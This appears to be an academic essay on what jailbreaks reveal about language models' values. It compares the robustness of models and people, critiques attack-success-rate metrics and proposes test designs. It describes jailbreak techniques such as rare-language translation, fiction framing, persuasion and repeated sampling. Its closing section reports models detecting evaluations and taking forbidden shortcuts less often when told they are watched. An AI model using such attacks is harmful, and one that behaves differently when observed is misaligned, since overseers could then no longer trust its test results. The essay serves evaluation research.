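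Some evidence suggests that the assistant's preferences extend beyond the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help with mass poisoning. When the model continued the message, it made the coin land on the puzzle's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, its base model typically showed no preference. Post-training had therefore affected text the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues say this could mean that the underlying model has acquired preferences, or only that the assistant's traits carry over to other characters.

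### Whose value is it?

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask what the mental states of a language model would belong to, if it has any. Their three candidates are the model as it runs in a single conversation, the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, and the set of mechanisms that produces a given persona wherever it appears. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, defends a view similar to the first, that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory.

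If the value belongs to the conversation as a whole, the pirate's answer counts against the same entity that refused earlier. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think the same man survived with a different character. He kept his memories, and a new persona likewise has access to the earlier conversation.

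If the value belongs to a persona, the pirate lacks it, but the assistant neither lacked it nor performed it badly, because the assistant wasn't active. We shouldn't judge the assistant by what the pirate did. If the value belongs to the whole model, it is at most a local value, one that holds only while the assistant is active. So we can't classify displacement as a missing value or a blocked one until we decide whether we are judging the persona or the model.

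A chatbot that talks like a pirate may still be using its assistant persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas, which are stable and affect a wide range of behaviour, from shallower roles that a persona can play. They cite research in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character did not. If the pirate was only a role the assistant was playing when the chatbot named the murderer, then the assistant is responsible for giving away the ending.

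### How firmly the model holds the character

Someone who cares about safety may think the distinction between persona and model doesn't matter, because developers release the whole model and not just its assistant persona. Shanahan and colleagues agree that a person tricked into sending money would get little comfort from learning that the system was only playing a role. Pettit's account of robust values also suggests that a commitment shouldn't disappear whenever someone asks for another character.

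We can accept this and still ask both what a model's assistant values and how easily the assistant is displaced. Lu and colleagues similarly distinguish constructing a persona from stabilising it, and conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant. One model might have a conscientious assistant that almost any story displaces, while another has an assistant that is indifferent to harm and that nothing displaces. Both would give harmful answers, but only the first would benefit much from activation capping.

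Researchers can measure displacement separately, and it varies by language and model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that a measure of the assistant persona fell from 47.0 in languages with plentiful training data to 20.3 in those with little. A weaker assistant persona might partly explain why translating a request into a rare language can work as an attack. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 leading models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted a great deal and others hardly at all. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so it doesn't show that their values changed.

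Training can also strengthen the assistant persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on material about the assistant's character from the start of pretraining with models given the same material only at the end. The models that had it from the start followed their written principles more closely and made better choices in dilemmas.

But the two questions may not be completely separate, because a conscientious assistant should object to being replaced by a villain. If a babysitter hands the children over to someone obviously dangerous, we blame the babysitter for what happens next. This applies to a model only if the assistant had a chance to object. In a preliminary experiment on one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin found that the persona seemed to be active while the model was writing but not while it read the user's messages. If that holds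 more widely, an attack that fits into the opening message could displace the assistant before it writes anything. In an attack that builds up over many turns, the assistant still writes the early replies, so it has several chances to stop.

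## Fair comparisons between models and people

We blame a babysitter who lets children come to harm because we think most babysitters would have kept them safe. People often judge a jailbroken model the same way. They decide that no person would fall for the trick that worked and conclude that the model can't care much about harm. Millière makes a careful version of this comparison. He finds it "hard to imagine" people falling for the attacks he describes, even when the attacker's story is plausible, but he adds that people aren't invulnerable.

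He may be right, but imagining what people would do is a poor substitute for a fair test. Firestone proposes three rules for species-fair comparisons. Researchers can put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He drew these rules from experiments on vision, but they also apply to jailbreaks.

### Human limits on machines

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly to make a computer-vision network misidentify it, for example by calling a school bus an ostrich. People usually notice nothing wrong with the picture, so some researchers concluded that networks and people process images very differently. Firestone objects that the two don't receive the same image. The network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person looks at a screen that may be unable to display the smallest changes, through an eye that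 blurs much of what it takes in.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) took ten image-recognition networks, gave each a layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, and searched for alterations that fooled all ten. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people, usually for 63 milliseconds, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on these pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same alteration added upside down, so visual clutter alone doesn't explain the result. When neither label was right, as when a picture of an aeroplane had been altered to suggest a dog, people tended to choose the label the researchers were aiming for.

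The alterations generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with enough time may be more robust, or may be vulnerable to other alterations that a search on networks doesn't find. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later showed people pairs of nearly identical pictures with no time limit and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the picture that networks favoured, but only a few percentage points more often than chance. Human limits therefore narrowed the gap between people and networks but did not close it, because in normal viewing people still go by what the picture shows, while networks go by the alteration.

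A language model also receives details that a person would ignore. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, point out that models process text as tokens, not letter by letter, which can cause errors in their arithmetic with large numbers. Splitting numbers into tokens from right to left can greatly improve their accuracy. A misspelling that a human reader hardly notices can give a model quite different tokens. The model also processes a run of stray characters, which a person would skip, like any other input.

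Testers could do for prompts what the artificial eye did for pictures by rewriting each attack in plain words, keeping the harmful request, and counting only the attacks that still work. This would imitate someone who takes a request over the phone and remembers what the caller wanted but not the exact words. Meaningless strings and odd spellings would disappear, while an attack that gives the model a reason to help should survive. The attacks that stopped working would still be a security problem, but they wouldn't show that models are easier to persuade than people.

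### Machine limits on people

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tried the reverse. They used 48 strange patterns that the image network AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. AlexNet has to pick a label from a fixed list, which has no option for a pattern that shows nothing. Zhou and Firestone showed 200 people each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and a random one from the set, and asked which the machine had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another version, they asked people what each pattern was and offered all 48 labels. Nine in ten people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

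Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. They thought people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and labels more tightly, agreement fell to nearly chance. The original experiment may therefore exaggerate how similar human and machine vision are. It still shows that people can give strange answers partly because their options are limited, since few people would call one of these patterns a bagel if they could just call it a pattern.

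A chatbot often works under restrictions that would make a person easier to trick. It may have only text to go on and no way to check the user's identity, consult a colleague or ring back later. Some models also have to answer at once. In an early draft titled *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Cameron Buckner complains that researchers compare the quick, intuitive judgements of networks with the reflective judgements of people. Someone who says no person would fall for a jailbreak is probably also picturing a person who is alert, unhurried and free to end the conversation.

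To apply Firestone's rule, the publisher of detective novels could hire people to do the chatbot's job. Each person would see one message and have a few seconds to reply, with nobody to ask. The publisher would tell them to be as helpful as possible and never to give away an ending. Some of them would probably write the murderer's name in a quiz answer key. If they did so about as often as the chatbot, its lapses would not be evidence that it cares less about spoilers than they do.

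### The clerk who forgets

Memory makes a particularly large difference. Many chatbots start each conversation knowing nothing of earlier ones, so an attacker can fail, start again and meet a model that has no reason to be suspicious. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so:

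*P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Imagine a careful clerk in a records office who must not give out private addresses. A caller with a made-up story has only a 0.1% chance of getting one.

| Number of calls | Chance of getting at least one address |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An ordinary clerk would start to recognise the caller's voice, warn the rest of the office and stop answering. If this happened after ten calls, the caller would have had about a 1% chance of getting an address. A clerk who forgot each call as soon as it ended would keep answering, and after 1,000 calls the caller's chance would be 63%. Both clerks are equally careful on each call, and nothing in the example suggests that one cares less about privacy. The forgetful clerk looks careless only to someone who hears that most determined callers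 eventually get an address.

We therefore can't compare a test that allows many attempts with our impression of how one person would respond to one con artist. Trying the trick once on each of 1,000 people would be a closer comparison. Criminals do much the same when they send fraudulent emails to everyone in a large organisation. In 2019, William Gordon and colleagues reported on simulated attacks of this kind at six American healthcare institutions, where staff clicked on about one in seven of nearly three million emails. An attacker may need only one click, although clicking a link is a much smaller lapse than explaining how to make a weapon.

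The formula is a simplification that fits best when an attacker repeats the same prompt and the model's replies vary by chance. If the model always refuses that prompt, *p* is zero and repetition achieves nothing. If the attacker changes the prompt after each failure, the chance of success may rise as they learn what works. Developers can also record suspicious conversations and block accounts, so the service can respond to past attempts that the model has no memory of. This makes the service safer, just as a call log would make the records office safer, but it doesn't make the model or the forgetful clerk more conscientious.

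### Attacks made for models

Giving people and machines the same test can make a comparison unfair. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise what was in them. The last, very small crop lowered people's recognition rate by 0.71 on average, but lowered the rate for computer-vision systems by only 0.14. They concluded that people rely on features and processes that these systems lack.

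But the team had chosen the crops by testing people. Funke and colleagues used a similar procedure in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) to find the smallest crops that a network could recognise. When they cropped those images a little further, the network's score fell by 0.99. So the network also had a sharp threshold, but on different parts of the picture. Firestone bases his rule about aligning tasks on this work. He compares aligning tasks to research on rewards, where a fair experiment offers money to adults and stickers to children.

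Saying that no person would fall for a jailbreak makes Ullman's mistake in reverse, because it judges people by attacks that became well known for working on chatbots. Attackers can automatically try thousands of wordings and keep the best, and with an open-weight model they can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. Elsayed and colleagues note that similar methods for images rely on access to a network's parameters, which nobody has for a brain. A con artist also can't try 1,000 openings on the same victim and erase the victim's memory after each one.

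It is therefore unsurprising that people resist jailbreaks. A fairer comparison would be between the attacks that work best on models and the tricks that work best on people.

### How easily people give way

People tend to underestimate how well tricks and pressure work on them. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that anthropofabulation, an inflated idea of human ability, distorts many criticisms of neural networks. Introspection and, in some cultures, common sense lead us to believe that we think rationally and that our surroundings and emotions hardly affect our decisions. The same inflated idea has also led to unfair comparisons with animals. For example, researchers tested children on the lap of a familiar caregiver but chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, and then treated the results as comparable.

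Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments show how wrong our expectations of people can be. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly severe electric shocks to a man in another room, who was actually an actor and received no shocks. Milgram had described the set-up to a group of students beforehand, and on average they expected about 1% of people to go all the way to 450 volts. In the version he published in 1963, 26 of the 40 volunteers did. Jerry Burger's partial replication, *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopped soon after 150 volts for ethical reasons. At 150 volts, the actor first demands to be let out. Seventy percent of Burger's volunteers were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's experiment.

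Many of Milgram's volunteers sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter while they obeyed. Their distress is some evidence that they cared about the man they thought they were shocking, even though they kept going. A record of the switches they pressed would not have shown that distress. A model's final answer may also leave out evidence of concern, which is one reason to look at its internal states as well. However, an internal signal of harm is weaker evidence of concern than a person's distress.

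A field test with nurses is closer to a jailbreak, because it used a false identity and an improper request. In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger telephone hospital wards, claim to be a doctor and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually a harmless substitute. Of 22 nurses, 21 were on their way to give it when the researchers stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977, but used a familiar drug and let nurses consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to obey. Because both conditions changed at once, we can't tell how much consultation helped. But the nurses in 1966 presumably cared about their patients as much as those in 1977, so the difference suggests that people's ability to resist such requests depends a great deal on what they know and whom they can ask.

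These studies don't compare people and models on equal terms, though. Milgram's volunteers had an authority figure in the room, and a nurse who defied a doctor might have worried about losing her job. A chatbot has no job to lose, and no authority figure has to be present when it answers. A leading model has also been trained on a great deal of text about fraud and manipulation, and it doesn't get tired. A fair comparison has to account for these advantages as well as the model's poor memory and isolation. When a model gives in to a mild request without being pressed, its failure is harder to excuse than a frightened nurse's.

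### Equal instructions and equal pressure

People often receive more help with a test than models do. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about nested sentences, where other clauses separate a verb from its subject. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching the verb to the subject in difficult cases. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those given to people.

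A human employee usually knows what the job is, who the customers are and that some of them lie. A test prompt may leave this information out, so it would be fair to add it. Lampinen gave models similar help in the form of a few examples, which can show a model what the task is but can't teach it English grammar. Telling the model to refuse anything harmful would go too far, because a model with no concern about harm might also obey.

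Cues in a test can also make a model look better than it is. Voudouris and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues. A model might similarly refuse test requests because their phrasing resembles that of harmful requests in its training data. A fair test has to remove such cues as well as obstacles.

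In *Call Me a Jerk* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people, such as appeals to authority, also work on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the techniques raised its compliance rate from about 33% to 72%. Some kinds of wording that influence people evidently influenced the model too. But the experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have resisted better. The model's refusals also weren't very firm, since it complied about a third of the time without any persuasion.

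Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared models with people directly, using existing results from people. In their task, a player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to see what is in them first. The researchers tested 14 models with various nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people without forcing them. People took a basket 88% of the time when it was the default, compared with 51% when it wasn't. GPT-4o and three other models took the default every time.

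Accepting the default was often sensible, because a simple rule had picked a promising basket. A better test of gullibility was a random suggestion made after the player's first choice. People followed it 25% of the time, while many models did so 42% to 77% of the time. The strongest reasoning models were mostly close to people. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no statistically significant difference from people on defaults, suggestions or highlighted information. But GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, and at a medium setting it did so less often than people.

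In this task, the gap in suggestibility between models and people was large for weaker models and for models answering quickly, but it almost disappeared for strong models with time to think. This is evidence against the claim that models in general are far more suggestible than people. The task involved prizes and not harm, so it doesn't show whether these models would resist a jailbreak.

### Gaps that fair tests leave open

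A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Firestone's example is the task of judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine image networks on such problems, and all of them did little or no better than chance. On one problem that people learned from about six examples, the best network failed after a million. Firestone could find nothing that put the networks at an unfair disadvantage. They chose between the same two answers as people did, the images were simple, and other animals could do similar tasks. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) adds that newborn ducklings can learn the idea of sameness from a single example.

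Firestone concluded that people and these particular networks really differed. Later work supports him but shows that the difference wasn't permanent. Funke and colleagues found that a deeper network, already trained on ordinary photographs, could solve the original problems after 28,000 examples. Other researchers found that such networks still did badly on unfamiliar types of shapes. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues then got nearly perfect results on unfamiliar shapes from some networks with a newer design (*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, 2023).

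Even the old design turned out to be adequate. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small networks like those in the original experiments in two ways on the same data. With ordinary training, the networks performed mostly at chance. With meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to many small tasks, a six-layer network was almost perfect on familiar types of shape and scored around 95% or more on most types that the researchers had left out of training. Similarly, if a model gives way more easily than people do in a fair test, this is evidence about that model and its training. It doesn't rule out that another language model could do better.

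For jailbreaks, a fair comparison removes much of the gap between models and people that comes from unlimited attempts and from attacks designed for the model. It also excludes attacks with no human equivalent, such as writing the first words of the model's reply. Millière's remaining claim is that a person who hears a suspicious story for the first time, with time to think, is more likely than a model to question it. This is plausible, especially given his point that models can recognise such a story as odd when asked. But his attacks were chosen because they work on models, and Cherep and colleagues' results suggest that any remaining gap in suggestibility may be small for the best models.

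The clearest remaining difference is how much a model's behaviour can depend on exact wording. Paraphrasing often weakens a carefully tuned jailbreak, whereas someone who gives in to a sad story would probably do so however the caller worded it. In the extreme case, a meaningless string can make a model drop a refusal. No known sequence of nonsense syllables makes people give up their principles, though nobody can search for one in people as attackers search for strings that work on models. The experiments with images suggest that people may be slightly sensitive to such things, but a slight bias in choosing between two nearly identical pictures is a much smaller effect than abandoning a refusal. If a meaningless string makes a model drop a refusal, its refusals evidently depend partly on features of the text that have nothing to do with harm, which is different from being gullible.

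## How to design and read alignment tests

If a meaningless string can get forbidden answers out of a model, its developer has to treat that as a serious problem, even if no ordinary user would ever type it. Someone who wants to know what the model is like may care more about what it does in a million ordinary conversations. Both concerns are sensible, but they call for different tests, and people often use a single score for both.

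### What someone can get and what the model tends to do

A worst-case question is whether anyone can get a certain output from a system by any method, while a dispositional question is what a model tends to do in particular circumstances, such as first messages from ordinary customers or an hour of effort by an amateur attacker. The circumstances have to be part of the question, as they are in Ward and colleagues' definition of a trait.

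One successful jailbreak is enough to answer the worst-case question of whether anyone can obtain a forbidden answer. We don't need to know whether the model noticed the harm or how it would have handled a thousand other conversations. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The answer to the worst-case question is therefore the same for all of these systems, whatever their models were like.

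According to the announcement, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. This improves safety because many attackers will give up before then. But better filters could explain the increase as easily as a more reluctant model could.

The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose 20,000 readers use the publisher's chatbot in a week and three of them get it to name a murderer. The chatbot is very reliable in ordinary use, but if one of the three posts the name online, anyone can read it. Suppose another chatbot would tell anyone anything, but a filter deletes every message that contains a murderer's name. Readers may never learn an ending from it, even though the chatbot itself has no tendency to keep endings secret.

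To find a model's worst-case behavior, testers should use the most skilled attackers available and let them keep trying. This is a bad way to estimate how the model tends to behave, because that requires a fair sample of the circumstances in question, including the many where nothing goes wrong.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which in its common form is:

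*attack success rate = requests with at least one successful answer / all requests tested*

The result of a jailbreak test depends on how many answers the attacker gets for each request and how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) varied both. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways. The crudest method counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Another used a classifier trained on human preferences. The third used a larger model to grade how specific and convincing each answer was, with refusals scored zero. The table shows the average results for three of the attacks.

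| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Grading by a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the least successful by the third. The team read one model's 50 final answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated translation as the task. These answers contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker and aren't evidence that the model was willing to.

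Researchers have known about this problem for some time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic for GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent. They then had people rate 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 for how fully the attack had worked. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated these ratings by 0.48 on average. Their own scoring method, which Nguyen and colleagues adapted for the grading by a larger model, overestimated them by only 0.01:

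*score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2*

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues explain that a model gives useful harmful information only if it is willing and able to, so the score depends on both.

For safety, the usefulness of a jailbroken model's answer is the right thing to measure, since a useless recipe does little damage. But a test of values should score the model's willingness to help separately from the quality of its help. A model that does its best to help a poisoner and gets the chemistry wrong has shown the same disposition as one that gets it right. Attacks can also reduce a model's ability without restoring its reluctance. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that some jailbreaks got models to answer questions they had been set up to refuse but cut their accuracy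 by as much as 92%. A low score on such an attack may therefore mean only that the model tried to help and failed.

The number of attempts can change the results just as much. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed the science-fiction attack one answer per request and an attack that kept rewording the request up to 25. The rewording attack succeeded more often, 64% to 32%. They then allowed each attack at most five answers and cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, and the science-fiction attack succeeded more often, 66% to 16%. Because they changed the number of answers and the number of searches together, we can't tell which mattered more. Neither ranking shows which attack is stronger in general.

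Their most interesting experiment used no attack. They sent Llama 2 each of the 50 harmful requests in plain words, 100 times, at an ordinary setting for randomness. With one answer per request, none of the three grading methods counted any answer as successful. With 100 answers per request, at least one was successful for 50% of the requests according to the larger model's grading, for all of them according to the search for refusal phrases, and for about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

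A patient attacker can get an answer to about half of these requests, but the model may still refuse nearly every time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.7% would be enough to produce the 50% result. Either figure could be a fair summary of the experiment, depending on whether the reader wants to know what a persistent attacker can get or what the model tends to do.

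Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out, although they leave open whether some of the extra successes are incoherent answers that the judge misclassified. Their study is small, and they did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the figures vary by chance, but their advice is sensible. Testers should send the plain request as many times as the disguised one, to separate the effect of the disguise from the effect of asking again. They should also show how successes accumulate as attempts increase, and report separately how harmful the answers are and how much effort it took to get them.

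### How much one success should change our minds

We can't infer what a model values from even an accurate jailbreak success rate, because jailbreaks may work on models both with and without a given value. The invented numbers below show how much difference this makes.

Suppose we begin with no idea whether a model values avoiding harm, so we give it a probability of 50%. We try a very effective jailbreak, which succeeds with probability 0.90 on a model that has the value and 0.99 on a model that lacks it. It succeeds. The probability that the model has the value is now:

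*0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48*

It has hardly moved, because we expected the jailbreak to work in either case. We then remind the model that the answer could hurt someone, and it withdraws its help. Suppose a model with the value recovers in this way with probability 0.7, and a model without it with probability 0.2. The new probability is:

*(0.90 × 0.7) / (0.90 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.76*

| What the tester sees | Probability that the model has the value |
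|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The jailbreak succeeds | 48% |
| The jailbreak succeeds, then the model recovers | 76% |
| The jailbreak succeeds, then the model does not recover | 25% |

The reminder is a better test than the jailbreak because its result depends more on whether the model has the value. A failed jailbreak would also have been informative, because with these numbers a model that has the value is ten times as likely to resist as one that lacks it (0.10 against 0.01). Resistance would have raised the probability that the model has the value to 91%. That conclusion would be a mistake if a filter had stopped the attack or the developer had trained the model on that exact prompt, because a model without the value would then also be likely to resist.

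Multiplying the chances assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the model has the value. That means the chance of recovery must be 0.7 even among models with the value that have just given way. This may well be false, because the models that give way could be the ones in which the value is weakest, and these might recover less often. If their chance of recovery were only 0.4, the final figure would be 65% instead of 76%.

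The same assumption matters when testers repeat a test. A model that obeys one reminder out of habit will probably obey two more in slightly different words, so the second and third recoveries add very little evidence. If we treated each recovery as independent evidence, the three together would seem to raise the probability to over 97%.

Recovery doesn't prove that a model has the value, even when the assumption holds. In this example, a model without the value still recovers one time in five, perhaps because it takes the reminder as an instruction, as the reward-trained Qwen model may have done. The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who first gave the model only a 10% chance of having the value would end at 26% after the same two results.

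Nobody knows the true chances for any real model. The calculation still helps in choosing tests, because it shows that a tester learns little from another attack that would work on almost any model. A more useful test is one where a model that cares about harm would probably behave differently from one that doesn't.

### Six tests on one request

No single test can identify why a jailbreak worked, but several tests on the same request can rule out some explanations. Suppose the publisher's chatbot named the murderer in the answer key to a long quiz, and the publisher then added a filter that deletes messages containing the name. A tester could proceed as follows.

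The tester first asks the plain question, "Who is the murderer?", as many times as the quiz request will later be sent. If the chatbot often answers, it has little reluctance for the quiz to overcome. The tester then checks whether the chatbot recognises the harm by showing it the finished quiz and asking whether the answer key would spoil the book for someone halfway through. This happens in a separate conversation because the question could remind the chatbot of the harm. If the tester has access to the model's internal states, a probe can provide a second check.

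The tester then sends the quiz request itself and reads the answers, counting as leaks only those that name the murderer. Answer keys that name the wrong character deserve a separate note, since the chatbot may have meant to reveal the ending.

To test for recovery, the tester removes the suspected cause of the lapse and changes nothing else. If the suspected cause is the length of the quiz, the tester asks for three questions instead of 30, including the one about the murderer. A comparison request should instead change something that shouldn't matter, such as the quiz's title. If the chatbot keeps the secret in both tests, the length was probably not the problem, and the lapse depended on the exact wording of the original request.

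The test should also include harmless requests that look like the harmful one, such as a quiz on the first chapter, or a question about who the murderer is in a story the reader wrote and pasted in. Without these, a chatbot that refuses every quiz would seem to protect endings perfectly. The tester runs every request without the filter to get evidence about the chatbot itself, and again with the filter to see what readers can get.

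The pattern of results is more useful than any one of them:

| Pattern of results without the filter | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| The chatbot calls the key a spoiler, reveals the name in long quizzes but not short ones, and answers harmless look-alikes | It tends to protect endings, and length interferes |
| It calls the key a spoiler but reveals the name in quizzes of any length, and keeps the secret in ordinary conversation | It protects endings in conversation but not in quizzes |
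| It doesn't see that the key is a spoiler | It fails to recognise the harm, so the lapse is little evidence of what it cares about |
| It keeps the secret but also refuses the harmless look-alikes | It reacts to the form of the request or to words such as "murderer" |

The tester should write down what each explanation predicts before running the tests, to avoid making excuses for the results afterwards. Even the first pattern in the table shows only a tendency, which the length of a quiz can interfere with. To find out whether that tendency is a value, the tester would have to repeat the tests with films, plot summaries, birthday poems and other requests unlike those in the chatbot's training.

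### Right answers for the right reasons

A chatbot might also pass all six tests merely because its training happened to cover similar cases. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) addresses this problem for moral behaviour in general. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence here requires more than competence in the linguists' sense, because a model could have the capacity to give the right answer without giving it for the right reason. It is therefore closer to having a value.

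The roadmap gives three reasons to test for moral competence, which are to predict how models will behave, to help the public trust them the right amount, and to justify any claim that a model has moral capacities. An article from UAB, the university of one of the paper's co-authors, uses the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. A hospital would want to know that the model chose a patient because of medical need rather than, say, the order of the names. A list of good decisions can't show this if the neediest patient always happened to be listed first.

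Haas and colleagues propose a suite of "adversarial and confirmatory evaluations". An adversarial test of the publisher's chatbot might try to change its decision by varying something irrelevant, such as the reader's tone or spelling. A confirmatory test might vary something relevant and check that the decision changes. For example, the chatbot should give the ending to a reader whose copy is missing its last page, but not to one who is merely impatient. Jailbreak research has mostly produced adversarial tests. Used alone, these favour a model that never changes its decision, even when it should.

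The roadmap also names difficulties in marking such tests. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and their importance varies with the context. If a chatbot changes its answer when a tester changes one detail, that detail may have mattered for a reason the tester hadn't thought of. People around the world also disagree about what is right, so a model with users in many countries can't be marked against one group's opinions. This problem already affects collections of harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found that one collection lists a question about cannabis edibles as forbidden, although these are legal in many places and GPT-4 answers the question readily. Answering it doesn't show that a model has bad values. Claims about values are better based on the clearest cases, such as requests for help with mass poisoning, which don't raise this problem.

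Existing moral tests have other weaknesses. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise them for relying on ready-made scenarios, marking the verdict instead of the reasoning, and rarely checking whether a model can tell that it needs more information. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also doubt that current tests examine the kind of moral reasoning that real use requires.

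The complaint about missing information applies to jailbreaks that rely on a false story. Most jailbreak tests record only whether the model complied. But when a reader claims that their book is missing its last page, a sensible chatbot might first ask what happens on the last page they have, as a bookseller probably would. The question is easy for an honest reader to answer and would expose many liars, so a test should let the model ask it and should not count it as a refusal.

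### When a model suspects a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, but this assumption is becoming less safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

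A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Only a lack of invariance makes test results misleading. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found good evidence of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit conversations, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that the company gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

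One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns cheating on a task rather than harmful requests.

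Fable 5.2's improvement, a drop from 34% to 7%, has at least two explanations. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, which would be evidence that its good behaviour is partly put on for observers. Or the added line may have drawn its attention to its own behaviour, much as a reminder about safety would. In that case the drop looks like a recovery, which would be evidence that the model holds the value.

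This is a particular problem for the recovery test, because a reminder about harm in the middle of a conversation could easily make a model suspect it is being tested. In the invented example, a model without the value recovered with probability 0.2. Suppose suspicion raised that to 0.6, because such a model tries to look good whenever it thinks someone is checking. The probability that the model has the value would then end at 51% instead of 76%, and we would learn almost nothing from the reminder.

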